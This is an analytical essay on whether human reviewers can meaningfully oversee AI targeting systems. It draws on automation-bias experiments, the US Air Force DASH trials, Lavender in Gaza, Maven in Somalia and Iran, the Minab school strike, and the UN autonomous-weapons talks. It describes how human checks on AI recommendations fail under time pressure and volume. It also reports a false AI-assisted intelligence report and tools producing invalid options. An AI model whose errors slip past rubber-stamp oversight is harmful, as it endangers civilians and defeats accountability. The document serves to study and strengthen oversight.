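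Jain and colleagues also ran the most useful experiment on what to show people, giving separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output for the statements on which it was least confident. When the AI was right, raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Handing these statements to raters who saw only the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, two percentage points more than handing them to unaided raters.

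A targeting screen built on this result would show the analyst the image, the time it was taken and the records linked to the truck, but omit the label "rocket launcher". This design is promising but untested. Quotations from web pages are easier to evaluate than a blurred image, and the label is part of what makes recognition software fast. The Israeli experiment with source details measured approvals, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the design would make analysts more accurate.

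Evidence can also persuade people more than it should. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two sources agreed. Participants followed the AI more when they saw the sources agree, but seeing them disagree made no difference. Outside this experiment, agreement between independent sources, such as radar and video, will often be a sign that the system is right. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate results only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

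The evidence that an AI's explanations help is poor, though many people expect them to. Ryseff, the RAND analyst, writes that experiments have repeatedly found that explanations make people defer to an AI more without making the team more accurate. One reason he gives is that people tend to believe what they are told unless they notice signs of deception, and an AI shows none of the usual signs. The other is that an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to find the right one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

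Explanations did raise accuracy in the used-car experiment, but mainly because people followed the AI more, which helps when the AI is right three times in four. In the trivia tournaments, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. This fits the fact-checking result, since people can check a clue for themselves. "The vehicle has a launch rail behind the cab" is therefore likely to be a better explanation than a paragraph about the software's reasoning, provided the analyst looks for the rail.

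Studies of confidence displays conflict. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who saw the AI's confidence relied on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In the fact-checking study, people over-relied on verdicts shown with a confidence score, even though the AI's confidence in those cases was never above 62%. The difference may come from how well the scores separated right from wrong answers. In one trivia game, one AI gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence while another gave the right one with 87%, so a team that followed the higher number would have lost the points. An army should probably not display a score until it has tested it where analysts will use it.

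A clearer display can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned screen for reviewing the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Reviewers found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising an AI agent on programming tasks, found that participants were often highly confident while missing hidden defects. Some had run only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Similarly, an analyst could confirm that the coordinates match the picture and that the file is complete without learning whether the truck in the picture carries rockets or bread.

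### Training, planted errors and second reviewers

General training about AI doesn't seem to be enough. NEJM Clinician summarises *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for some of the physicians, who scored significantly lower than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions other recent research suggesting that AI assistance helps physicians more when they receive such training.

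There is better evidence for training people on a particular system's weaknesses, notably from Cabrera and colleagues' bird experiment, where warnings helped people. Ryseff proposes that soldiers learn such weaknesses by using prototypes in exercises, much as they learn the habits of human teammates. Practice of this kind cut the trivia players' error rate from 28% to 18% over the rounds, but they found out quickly when they were wrong. An exercise can give analysts the same feedback, because the organisers know what every vehicle is.

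People who first see a system make no mistakes can come to trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A contractor's demonstration on carefully chosen images could have a similar effect on a targeting cell.

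CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination, that units go through regular certification, and that they record both system flaws and user mistakes. These steps are sensible, and such records would have been valuable to Patriot crews in 2003. But the examination would have to test whether operators catch errors. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways of checking human oversight under the European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military systems. A checklist can confirm that an operator knows about automation bias and has a stop button. A test would measure how many faulty outputs the operator catches while monitoring a system for a set time.

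An army could run such a test during normal work by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Suppose the software makes 10 wrong recommendations in 1,000, and supervisors add 40 more. Wrong recommendations then make up almost 5% of what analysts see instead of 1%, which gives analysts practice and counteracts the prevalence effect. If analysts catch 28 of the 40 planted errors, the army can estimate that they catch about 70% of wrong recommendations, give or take 14 percentage points. The army couldn't get this figure from an approval log, which doesn't show which approvals were mistakes.

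Planting errors may make analysts too ready to refuse real targets, or analysts may learn to recognise the fakes. The system must also make it impossible for a planted recommendation to reach a weapon. No published trial appears to have tested the method in a targeting cell, so the case for it rests on other kinds of work.

Adding reviewers can help if they work separately. In the fact-checking study, raters who did not see one another's answers were right 75.1% of the time individually, and a majority vote among an average of five or six raised this to 80.6%. A second analyst who reads "rocket launcher, confirmed" lacks that independence, as did the Patriot operators who all misidentified the same Navy jet. Talbert suggests that different people should find the target and authorise the strike, and that the authoriser should state in one sentence why the target qualifies. Talbert concedes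 that under pressure the sentence could become a formality. Both measures would help most if the authoriser had to look at the image before reading the finder's conclusion.

The last measure is Ryseff's proposal to train software on what people miss, such as well-hidden roadside bombs. The evidence for it is thin, and people's weaknesses change. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practised raters, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing these raters evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. An army that trains its analysts well would therefore have to retest its software with them.

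### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-publicised recent military trials of teaming are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week events in Las Vegas, companies build AI tools for the crews who manage air battles. DASH 2, in mid-2025, tested tools that choose a weapon for a target someone has already identified. It compared the speed, quantity and quality of crews' work with and without the tools.

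The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools took less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was "on par with human performance", and one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time before a correction that would have raised this above 90%. If only 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, somebody would have to find the 1,800 that weren't. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said that a tool might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, and that a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

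In DASH 3, held in September 2025, the tools had to plan whole operations, such as an airstrike or the protection of a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made, and that the tools took under a minute while people took about 19 minutes. The viability rates do measure errors, and they are serious evidence against the assumption that people plan better than machines.

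The experiment is much weaker evidence about teaming. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the 97% belongs to the best of six companies' tools, and that its developers had reformatted all the briefing data so the tool could use them. The human planners were mostly trained for air operations and faced unfamiliar problems under deliberate stress. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. More importantly, the published comparison is between the tool and people. It doesn't show how many bad plans a crew reviewing the tool's output would have caught, or how many good ones they would have spoiled.

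Reports on the 2026 trials contain even less about errors. A larger experiment in May was the closest of the series to target recognition, because it combined several tools, including some that identified and categorised objects. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), a captain says that a team that used to finish one task in 50 minutes to an hour could now finish five or six. The programme's director said that data analysis was continuing and early trends showed faster decisions. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) includes a photograph of another DASH in July. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, writes that software gave crews and developers immediate measurements of how they carried out each trial, and quotes a researcher who concluded that a well-designed team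 can free up an operator's attention. Henley gives no error rates and doesn't say whether operators used that attention to check the software.

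## What happens when speed and volume rise

When software frees an operator's attention, the operator can check each target more carefully, or the army can strike more targets. The fifth premise of the teaming argument is that higher speed and volume do not cancel the gain in accuracy. But when an army proposes, approves and strikes targets faster, reviewers can have too little time for each one. The number of strikes can also grow faster than the error rate falls.

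### Minutes per target

A simple division gives the time available for checking:

minutes per target = reviewer-hours × 60 ÷ number of targets

Ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day have 4,800 minutes between them. If they receive 40 targets that day, they can spend two hours on each. With 400 targets they have 12 minutes for each, and with 1,000 they have less than five. If the rules require two people to review every target separately, each person has half as long.

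The US Army's ambition for Maven was for about 20 people to make a thousand decisions an hour. Twenty people have 1,200 minutes between them in an hour, so each decision would get 72 seconds if they did nothing else. Many decisions would be quick dismissals, which would leave more time for the hard cases, but an average of 72 seconds is very tight if even a few targets are unfamiliar buildings in a town.

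Averages also hide the effect of queues. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes per target on average and can therefore handle six an hour. If targets arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a target's arrival to the end of its check:

hours = 1 ÷ (targets the reviewer can handle per hour − targets that arrive per hour)

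| Targets arriving per hour | Average time until the check is finished |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 2 hours |
| 5.9 | 10 hours |

In every row, the reviewer has enough time in theory. But a mobile launcher may drive away within an hour, so commanders will want shorter checks well before the work exceeds the reviewer's capacity. An army can avoid this by keeping spare reviewers, but they will look idle on quiet days, and a service that measures its targeting by efficiency will be tempted to cut them.

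### Fewer mistakes per strike, more mistakes in total

Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a month and ten of them hit the wrong target. It then adopts software that halves the error rate, from 10% to 5%, and lets it carry out 500 strikes a month. Now 25 strikes a month hit the wrong target. To keep the total at ten, the error rate would have to fall to 2%, a fifth of the original, because the army carries out five times as many strikes.

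This calculation probably understates the faster army's mistakes, because it assumes that the extra targets are as easy to identify as the first ones. Armies are likely to start with the targets they are surest of. Suppose 95 of the first 100 candidates on a list are real targets, but only 320 of the next 400. An army that strikes the first 100 makes five mistakes. If it strikes all 500, it makes 85. Its error rate rises from 5% to 17% because it has worked further down the list, even though the software hasn't become any worse.

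Faster targeting can offset the benefit of a lower error rate only when it leads to strikes that would not otherwise have happened. If an army has 500 lawful targets and will eventually strike all of them, software that halves the error rate will halve the number of wrongful strikes, however fast the campaign goes.

Somalia is a rough example. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Airwars' investigation with The Intercept, reports alleged US strikes in the two years before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.39 deaths per strike to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, roughly 35 correspond to the greater number of strikes and 19 to the increase in deaths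 per strike.

It's unclear whether Maven caused either part. Shortly before it arrived, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", dropped a requirement for near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Maven may have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused, but not enough to stop the total from tripling.

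Software can also lead to more strikes by finding things that people overlook. Shabibi describes a case from the October 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

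If Barakat's account is true, the software did what supporters of teaming hope for, because it detected something that people had missed. But detecting another vehicle only helps if someone then has time to find out who is inside, and there may be very little time during a raid.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the army used the system with little human oversight. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man, although they knew that about 10% of Lavender's results were errors. Nover, in *Israel's lethal AI*, puts the number of people Lavender identified at 37,000. All of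 these claims come from anonymous intelligence officers.

The Israeli military has not denied that Lavender exists. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it said the computer's output was only advisory and people made the key decisions. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a news summary, adds that the military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes. The officers' account contradicts the claim of careful review but not the claim that people made the decisions, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision. Nobody outside the military can settle which account is right without its records.

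At 20 seconds each, one person could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that the target was a man would have caught few of these errors, because most of the people wrongly marked were presumably men.

A half-hour check of every name would have taken 18,500 hours, or 37 days for fifty reviewers working ten hours a day. That is a heavy burden in wartime, but a large army could have managed it. The reported 20 seconds therefore looks more like a decision about how much checking to require than an unavoidable result of volume. The officers' account supports this, since they said the army did not require them to examine the intelligence behind Lavender's choices.

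If the officers are right, the third premise failed, because nobody could notice when Lavender was wrong. Automation bias may not have been the cause, since the officers knew roughly how often Lavender made mistakes and may have been following orders.

The number of civilian deaths also depended on how many bystanders commanders were prepared to kill. Fortune (2024) notes that the Israeli military had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative. After the attack of 7 October 2023, the military allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, according to intelligence sources cited in Sumability's *Israel's AI-powered targeting system under scrutiny over civilian deaths in Gaza*. It also used unguided bombs that destroyed entire homes.

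An invented example shows how much such a threshold matters. An army carries out 100 strikes on homes, and each kills the person targeted and an average of five bystanders. Ten of the people targeted are civilians the army misidentified, so the strikes kill 510 civilians in total. Perfect identification would prevent those ten strikes and save 60 civilians. A stricter limit that cut the average to two bystanders would save 300, even if the army still misidentified the same ten people.

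The limits commanders set on civilian deaths may therefore explain more of the deaths in Gaza than recognition errors do. The software still mattered, because an army that has to investigate each suspect by hand can't list 37,000 of them. A high limit for strikes on junior militants leads to far more civilian deaths once software has made those militants easy to find.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month, or more than 400 a day. Rainforest Journalism Fund cites an Airwars estimate of more than 91,000 US airstrikes in seven countries during the first 20 years of the war on terror, or about 12 a day. Targets and airstrikes are not quite the same unit,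 but the difference in pace is large.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review targets and that mistakes would follow. This is plausible, but outsiders can't calculate the minutes per target because the Pentagon hasn't published the number of reviewers or the time they spent.

An army that works through its target list quickly may run out of targets before the war ends. By July, Admiral Cooper of US Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the designated targets in Iran were mostly exhausted. This fits the idea that software only brings forward strikes that would have happened anyway. But commanders in that position may also accept new targets on weaker evidence. O'Connor doesn't say whether American commanders did.

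### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A provincial governor put the time at about 10:45, roughly an hour after the bombing began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), whose early count was at least 175 dead. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and a United Nations mission counted 157, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports. The mission also found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

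The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it carried out the strike is strong. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that no other country in the war is known to operate. Several news outlets have reported that a preliminary military inquiry found American forces likely responsible. A fuller investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

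Their accounts agree most on the role of old information. Two sources told Reuters (2026) in March that outdated targeting data might be to blame. *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that military databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. If the software and the reviewers both relied on that record, they made the same mistake, and the first premise failed.

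In 2019, years before the strike, at least one analyst noted changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to press reports summarised by The Decoder. Officials reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the analyst's warning never reached the commanders.

The most direct evidence that speed mattered comes from three sources who spoke to CNN. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their claim that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored these for "expediency". If this is true, the fifth premise failed as well. It would also be close to the opposite of automation bias, because the software gave a justified warning and people ignored it. Officials may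 have stopped taking the alerts seriously after seeing so many for buildings that had not changed, but that is only a guess.

Accounts differ on who or what selected the school. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Pentagon officials say Maven does not select or remove targets independently. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials say the compound was probably on a list the United States had built up over decades. The Bloomberg report and the former officials' account could both be partly true if Maven prioritized a site already on the list. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

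Albergotti's sources make the best case that more software would have helped. Satellite images showed that someone had added walls and a separate entrance, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Human reviewers missed these signs or failed to record them, and software that compares old and new images could have flagged them. The argument is convincing on the evidence available when Albergotti wrote in March, but CNN later reported that the targeting platform had produced warnings. Better detection software would have added another warning, which officials might also have ignored.

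Officials involved in the unreleased review also blamed over-reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The same officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts, so the headline overstates how much they blamed AI. ProPublica reports that the administration had dissolved the Pentagon's civilian protection mission before the war. Losing that mission would have weakened the checking of targets at any speed.

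More checking seems to have been feasible, though the size of the first day's attack made it inconvenient. Albergotti describes a practice in which people review targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 reviewer-hours, or about 21 people working 12 hours a day for two days. An internet search for each site would have taken much less time. A slower campaign might still have hit the school if its reviewers had kept using the same records, which years of earlier reviews had not corrected.

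Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World's summary, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened its reviews before strikes. These changes are sensible, but Maven still can't correct the official databases itself, and its new warnings will help only if officials have time to act on them and can't skip them.

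### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the Iran war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that this belief came from an intelligence report an analyst had used AI to write, and that the report was "entirely false". Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

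Keating says the case appears to be a textbook example of automation bias, but notes that CNN's report doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used the AI. The software may have invented the cargo and misled the analyst, or the analyst may have asked a leading question or given the software bad data. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where it came from.

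How anyone discovered the error is also unknown, though the answer would be useful to every army that relies on human checks. It would be good evidence for teaming if a second analyst caught the error by going back to the original sources, but not if someone learned of it through a lucky phone call. If the AI introduced the error, the third premise clearly failed with the first analyst, although somebody or something later caught the mistake.

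The case provides little evidence about volume, since it involved only one report, but it may provide some about speed. Boarding a ship takes hours to prepare, and commanders can call it off at almost any point. They have much less opportunity to correct a mistake once a missile is in flight, so an army that shortens the time from report to attack has less chance to find out that the report is wrong.

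### Restraint when every strike is lawful

Faster targeting could increase destruction even if the person and the machine never misidentified anything. Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, two Israeli legal scholars, base this argument on the law of war, which forbids some attacks but doesn't require an army to attack every lawful target. Shereshevsky explains that armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find and strike all the targets they are allowed to attack.

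Decision-support systems weaken that last limit. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose attackers expect each strike to kill one civilian, and that this is not excessive given the military advantage. An army using the human-led process would then kill up to 100 civilians a year, and one using the AI system up to 18,250, without either breaking the rule of proportionality. The rule applies to each attack separately, so it does little to limit the total.

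This is a serious problem for the accuracy claim because it would remain even if the first four premises were true. A pair with a very low error rate could still contribute to far more deaths than a more error-prone staff working from paper files. Whether that is worse depends on what the extra strikes achieve. If they end a war in a month instead of a year, they could save lives overall. Feldstein doubts that speed has had this effect in Iran, where fighting was still going on almost nine months later.

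Shereshevsky presents the argument as theory rather than an empirical finding, and leaves open whether armies without these systems would destroy much less. In a bitter urban war, they might strike as widely as their staff could manage. An army with plenty of bombs and few precise targets might do even worse and shell whole neighbourhoods. Aircraft, munitions and crews also limit the number of strikes, so an army with 50 new targets a day may not be able to attack them all. The argument that these systems increase destruction is convincing, but nobody has measured by how much.

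Shereshevsky and Shany explore, as one remedy, a stricter rule for strikes that use such systems. The law could presume a strike unlawful if civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that defenders might respond by hiding more of their forces among civilians. If the stricter limit applied only to AI-assisted strikes, an army could also avoid it by switching the software off, even where the software made identification more accurate. A limit on every strike would not create that incentive, though armies would probably resist it more.

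### The case for faster targeting

Supporters can reply that an army may spend the time it saves on checking. Suppose an analyst used to need an hour per target, with 50 minutes for gathering information and ten for checking it. Software reduces the gathering to five minutes. With the same number of analysts, the time left for checking depends on how many more targets the army takes on:

| Number of targets compared with before | Total minutes per target | Minutes left for checking |
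|---|---|---|
| The same | 60 | 55 |
| Twice as many | 30 | 25 |
| Four times as many | 15 | 10 |
| Ten times as many | 6 | 1 |

The army can handle twice as many targets and still check each one for more than twice as long as before. Checking suffers only when volume rises above four times the old level. Maven reportedly cut the staff needed from more than 2,000 people to about 20, which would leave a lot of room for extra checking. An army that kept 200 people would still have cut its staff by 90%, and could give each target ten times as much attention as the cell of 20.

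Speed can also protect civilians directly. A commander who is hard to reach except at home may spend ten minutes alone on an empty road, and an army that can approve a strike in five minutes can attack there rather than later at home, near the commander's family. A quick strike can also destroy a launcher before it fires at a town. These benefits come from acting quickly on a particular target, which doesn't require an army to strike hundreds of targets a day.

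Slower forces have also killed large numbers of civilians. Airwars estimates that strikes by the American-led coalition killed at least 1,600 civilians in the Syrian city of Raqqa during the 2017 campaign, which ended before Maven's algorithms reached Iraq and Syria. Its upper estimate for the first 20 years of the war on terror is 48,308 civilians killed, or about one for every two airstrikes. The crew of USS Vincennes killed 290 people without modern AI. Critics who compare today's systems with a careful human staff are therefore using a standard that armies have often failed to meet.

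That makes it easier for a faster force to do better than its predecessors, but it isn't evidence that any has. Such evidence would require a reliable count of civilian deaths before and after the software arrived, which armies seldom have. In the war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the coalition accepted that it had killed 1,417 civilians, while Airwars estimated at least 8,300. For the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, the United States has conceded only 3% of the civilian harm in Airwars's lowest estimates. A force that overlooks most of the deaths it causes can't tell from its own records whether new software has reduced them.

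Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, makes much the same point to O'Connor. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Such checks take staff and time, and an army that strikes ten times as many targets will need about ten times as many checks.

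## Whether the person's part is still a judgement

The sixth premise of the teaming argument is that the work left to people is a judgement. The moral claim depends on this premise, because someone who only passes on the machine's answer has not decided that killing is justified. Staff could merely pass on its answers even if the army gave them enough time to check every target.

### What a judgement requires

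To judge a strike, a person has to form a view of this particular target from evidence about it, and that view has to affect whether the strike goes ahead. At least five conditions have to hold:

| Condition | What it would mean for the bakery's truck | A case where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | The approver can open the image and the records behind the label | The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol and had little to check it against |
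| Time | The approver can study them before the strike has to go ahead | Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked |
| Competence | The approver can tell a launcher from a delivery truck and knows how the software tends to fail | Patriot training did not cover the system's known misclassifications |
| A real option to refuse | A refusal stops the strike, and the approver can afford to refuse | The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had reason to fear that waiting would kill them |
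| Answerability | Someone can ask the approver for reasons afterwards, and the answer matters | Nobody asks about a false alarm that the records count as a success |

How much time a person needs depends on what they have to decide. The American weapons officer over Serbia had about twelve seconds, which was enough to recognise a church and steer the weapon away. Lavender's reviewers reportedly had longer, but they had to determine whether a man belonged to an armed group, which they couldn't do at a glance. A single minimum time for every target would be too strict for some strikes and far too lax for others.

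People can also divide a judgement between them. A C-RAM operator judges only whether the object is a rocket or mortar round and whether friendly aircraft are clear, because commanders have already decided that the gun should shoot such rounds down. This division seems acceptable for mortar rounds, but before a strike on a truck in a town, someone must also weigh the military advantage against the likely harm to people nearby. If the analyst leaves this to the commander, and the commander assumes the analyst has done it, nobody has made that judgement.

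### Two officers with the same record

Suppose two officers each receive 200 recommendations in a month, all of them correct, and approve every one. The first officer studies the image and the records each time, while the second presses "approve" while answering messages. Only the first has exercised judgement, even though their logs are identical.

The two officers differ in what they would have done if one of the recommendations had been the bakery's truck. An army could test this by planting errors. If the first officer refuses 15 of 20 planted recommendations and the second refuses none, the army has found a difference that would not appear in any record of correct strikes. Mistakes don't prove a lack of judgement either, since a careful analyst can study an image for an hour and still be wrong.

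The case is harder with a third officer, who has read the software's test results, knows that it makes one mistake in 10,000 under these conditions, and approves everything without opening the images. This officer is making a judgement, possibly a good one, but about the system rather than the target. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon makes the same judgement once, in advance, and the third officer's 200 separate approvals add nothing to it.

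Supporters of human approval therefore have to decide whether judging the system is enough. If it is, the army could drop the individual approvals without losing anything morally important. If each target needs its own judgement, the third officer isn't providing it, however good the results are. Armies that promise a human decision on every strike seem to be promising a judgement about each target, but many of their arrangements leave time only for judging the system.

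### "Appropriate levels" and "meaningful" control

The Pentagon's autonomy directive, 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from 2012, and the 2023 revision kept it. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that "appropriate" is flexible and that judgement over the use of force need not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander who chooses the area, the duration and the type of target could satisfy the directive without seeing any of the targets.

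Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally mean that a person understands how the weapon works, knows the conditions in which it will operate, can intervene in time, and is accountable for the result.

The American phrase lets the armed forces decide how much judgement is needed. "Meaningful" is also vague, but it at least rules out control that exists only on paper. A good standard would require both judgement and control, because an operator may be able to start, steer and stop a weapon without knowing what it is aimed at, and an analyst may judge a target well but be unable to stop the strike. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepts either "meaningful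 human control" or the UN draft's longer phrase, and says that the substance matters more than the term. It also wants an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control.

Neither standard clearly covers decision-support systems. The directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out possible targets to its operator, so the directive covers a gun with built-in recognition software. But a separate program such as Maven, which can send targets to many different weapons, is not obviously part of any of them. CSIS's proposal to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system would close this gap. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI apply more widely, but they require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from staff without specifying what an approver must see or how long a check should take.

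The Pentagon's deadline for updating the directive was around September 2026. A revision that changed only the rules for autonomous weapons would not affect most current AI-assisted targeting, because a person formally approves each strike.

### The UN talks in late 2026

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. The treaty's group of governmental experts has negotiated a text on these weapons. A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes them as weapons that can pick out a target and attack it "without intervention by a human operator". A system that waits for a person's approval doesn't seem to fit this description.

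The final version focuses on what a system can do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained just before the group adopted its report that only a system's capabilities matter, not its purpose or main function. A missile-defence battery with an automatic mode might therefore count even if its crew never uses that mode. Maven probably wouldn't, because it can't fire anything by itself. The chair also distinguished between a particular enemy formation that staff have chosen and a general category, such as tanks, within which the system chooses its own targets. A system that attacks within such a category is still covered.

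The wording on people also changed. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the version under discussion in September had "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply to both. Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control. Turkey put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event for the session on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

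The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a later preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but said each state should choose its form. Austria welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

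Some of the strictest proposals had already dropped out by then. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted that the July draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon, and a weapon that learned to treat it as a target might not detect the change.

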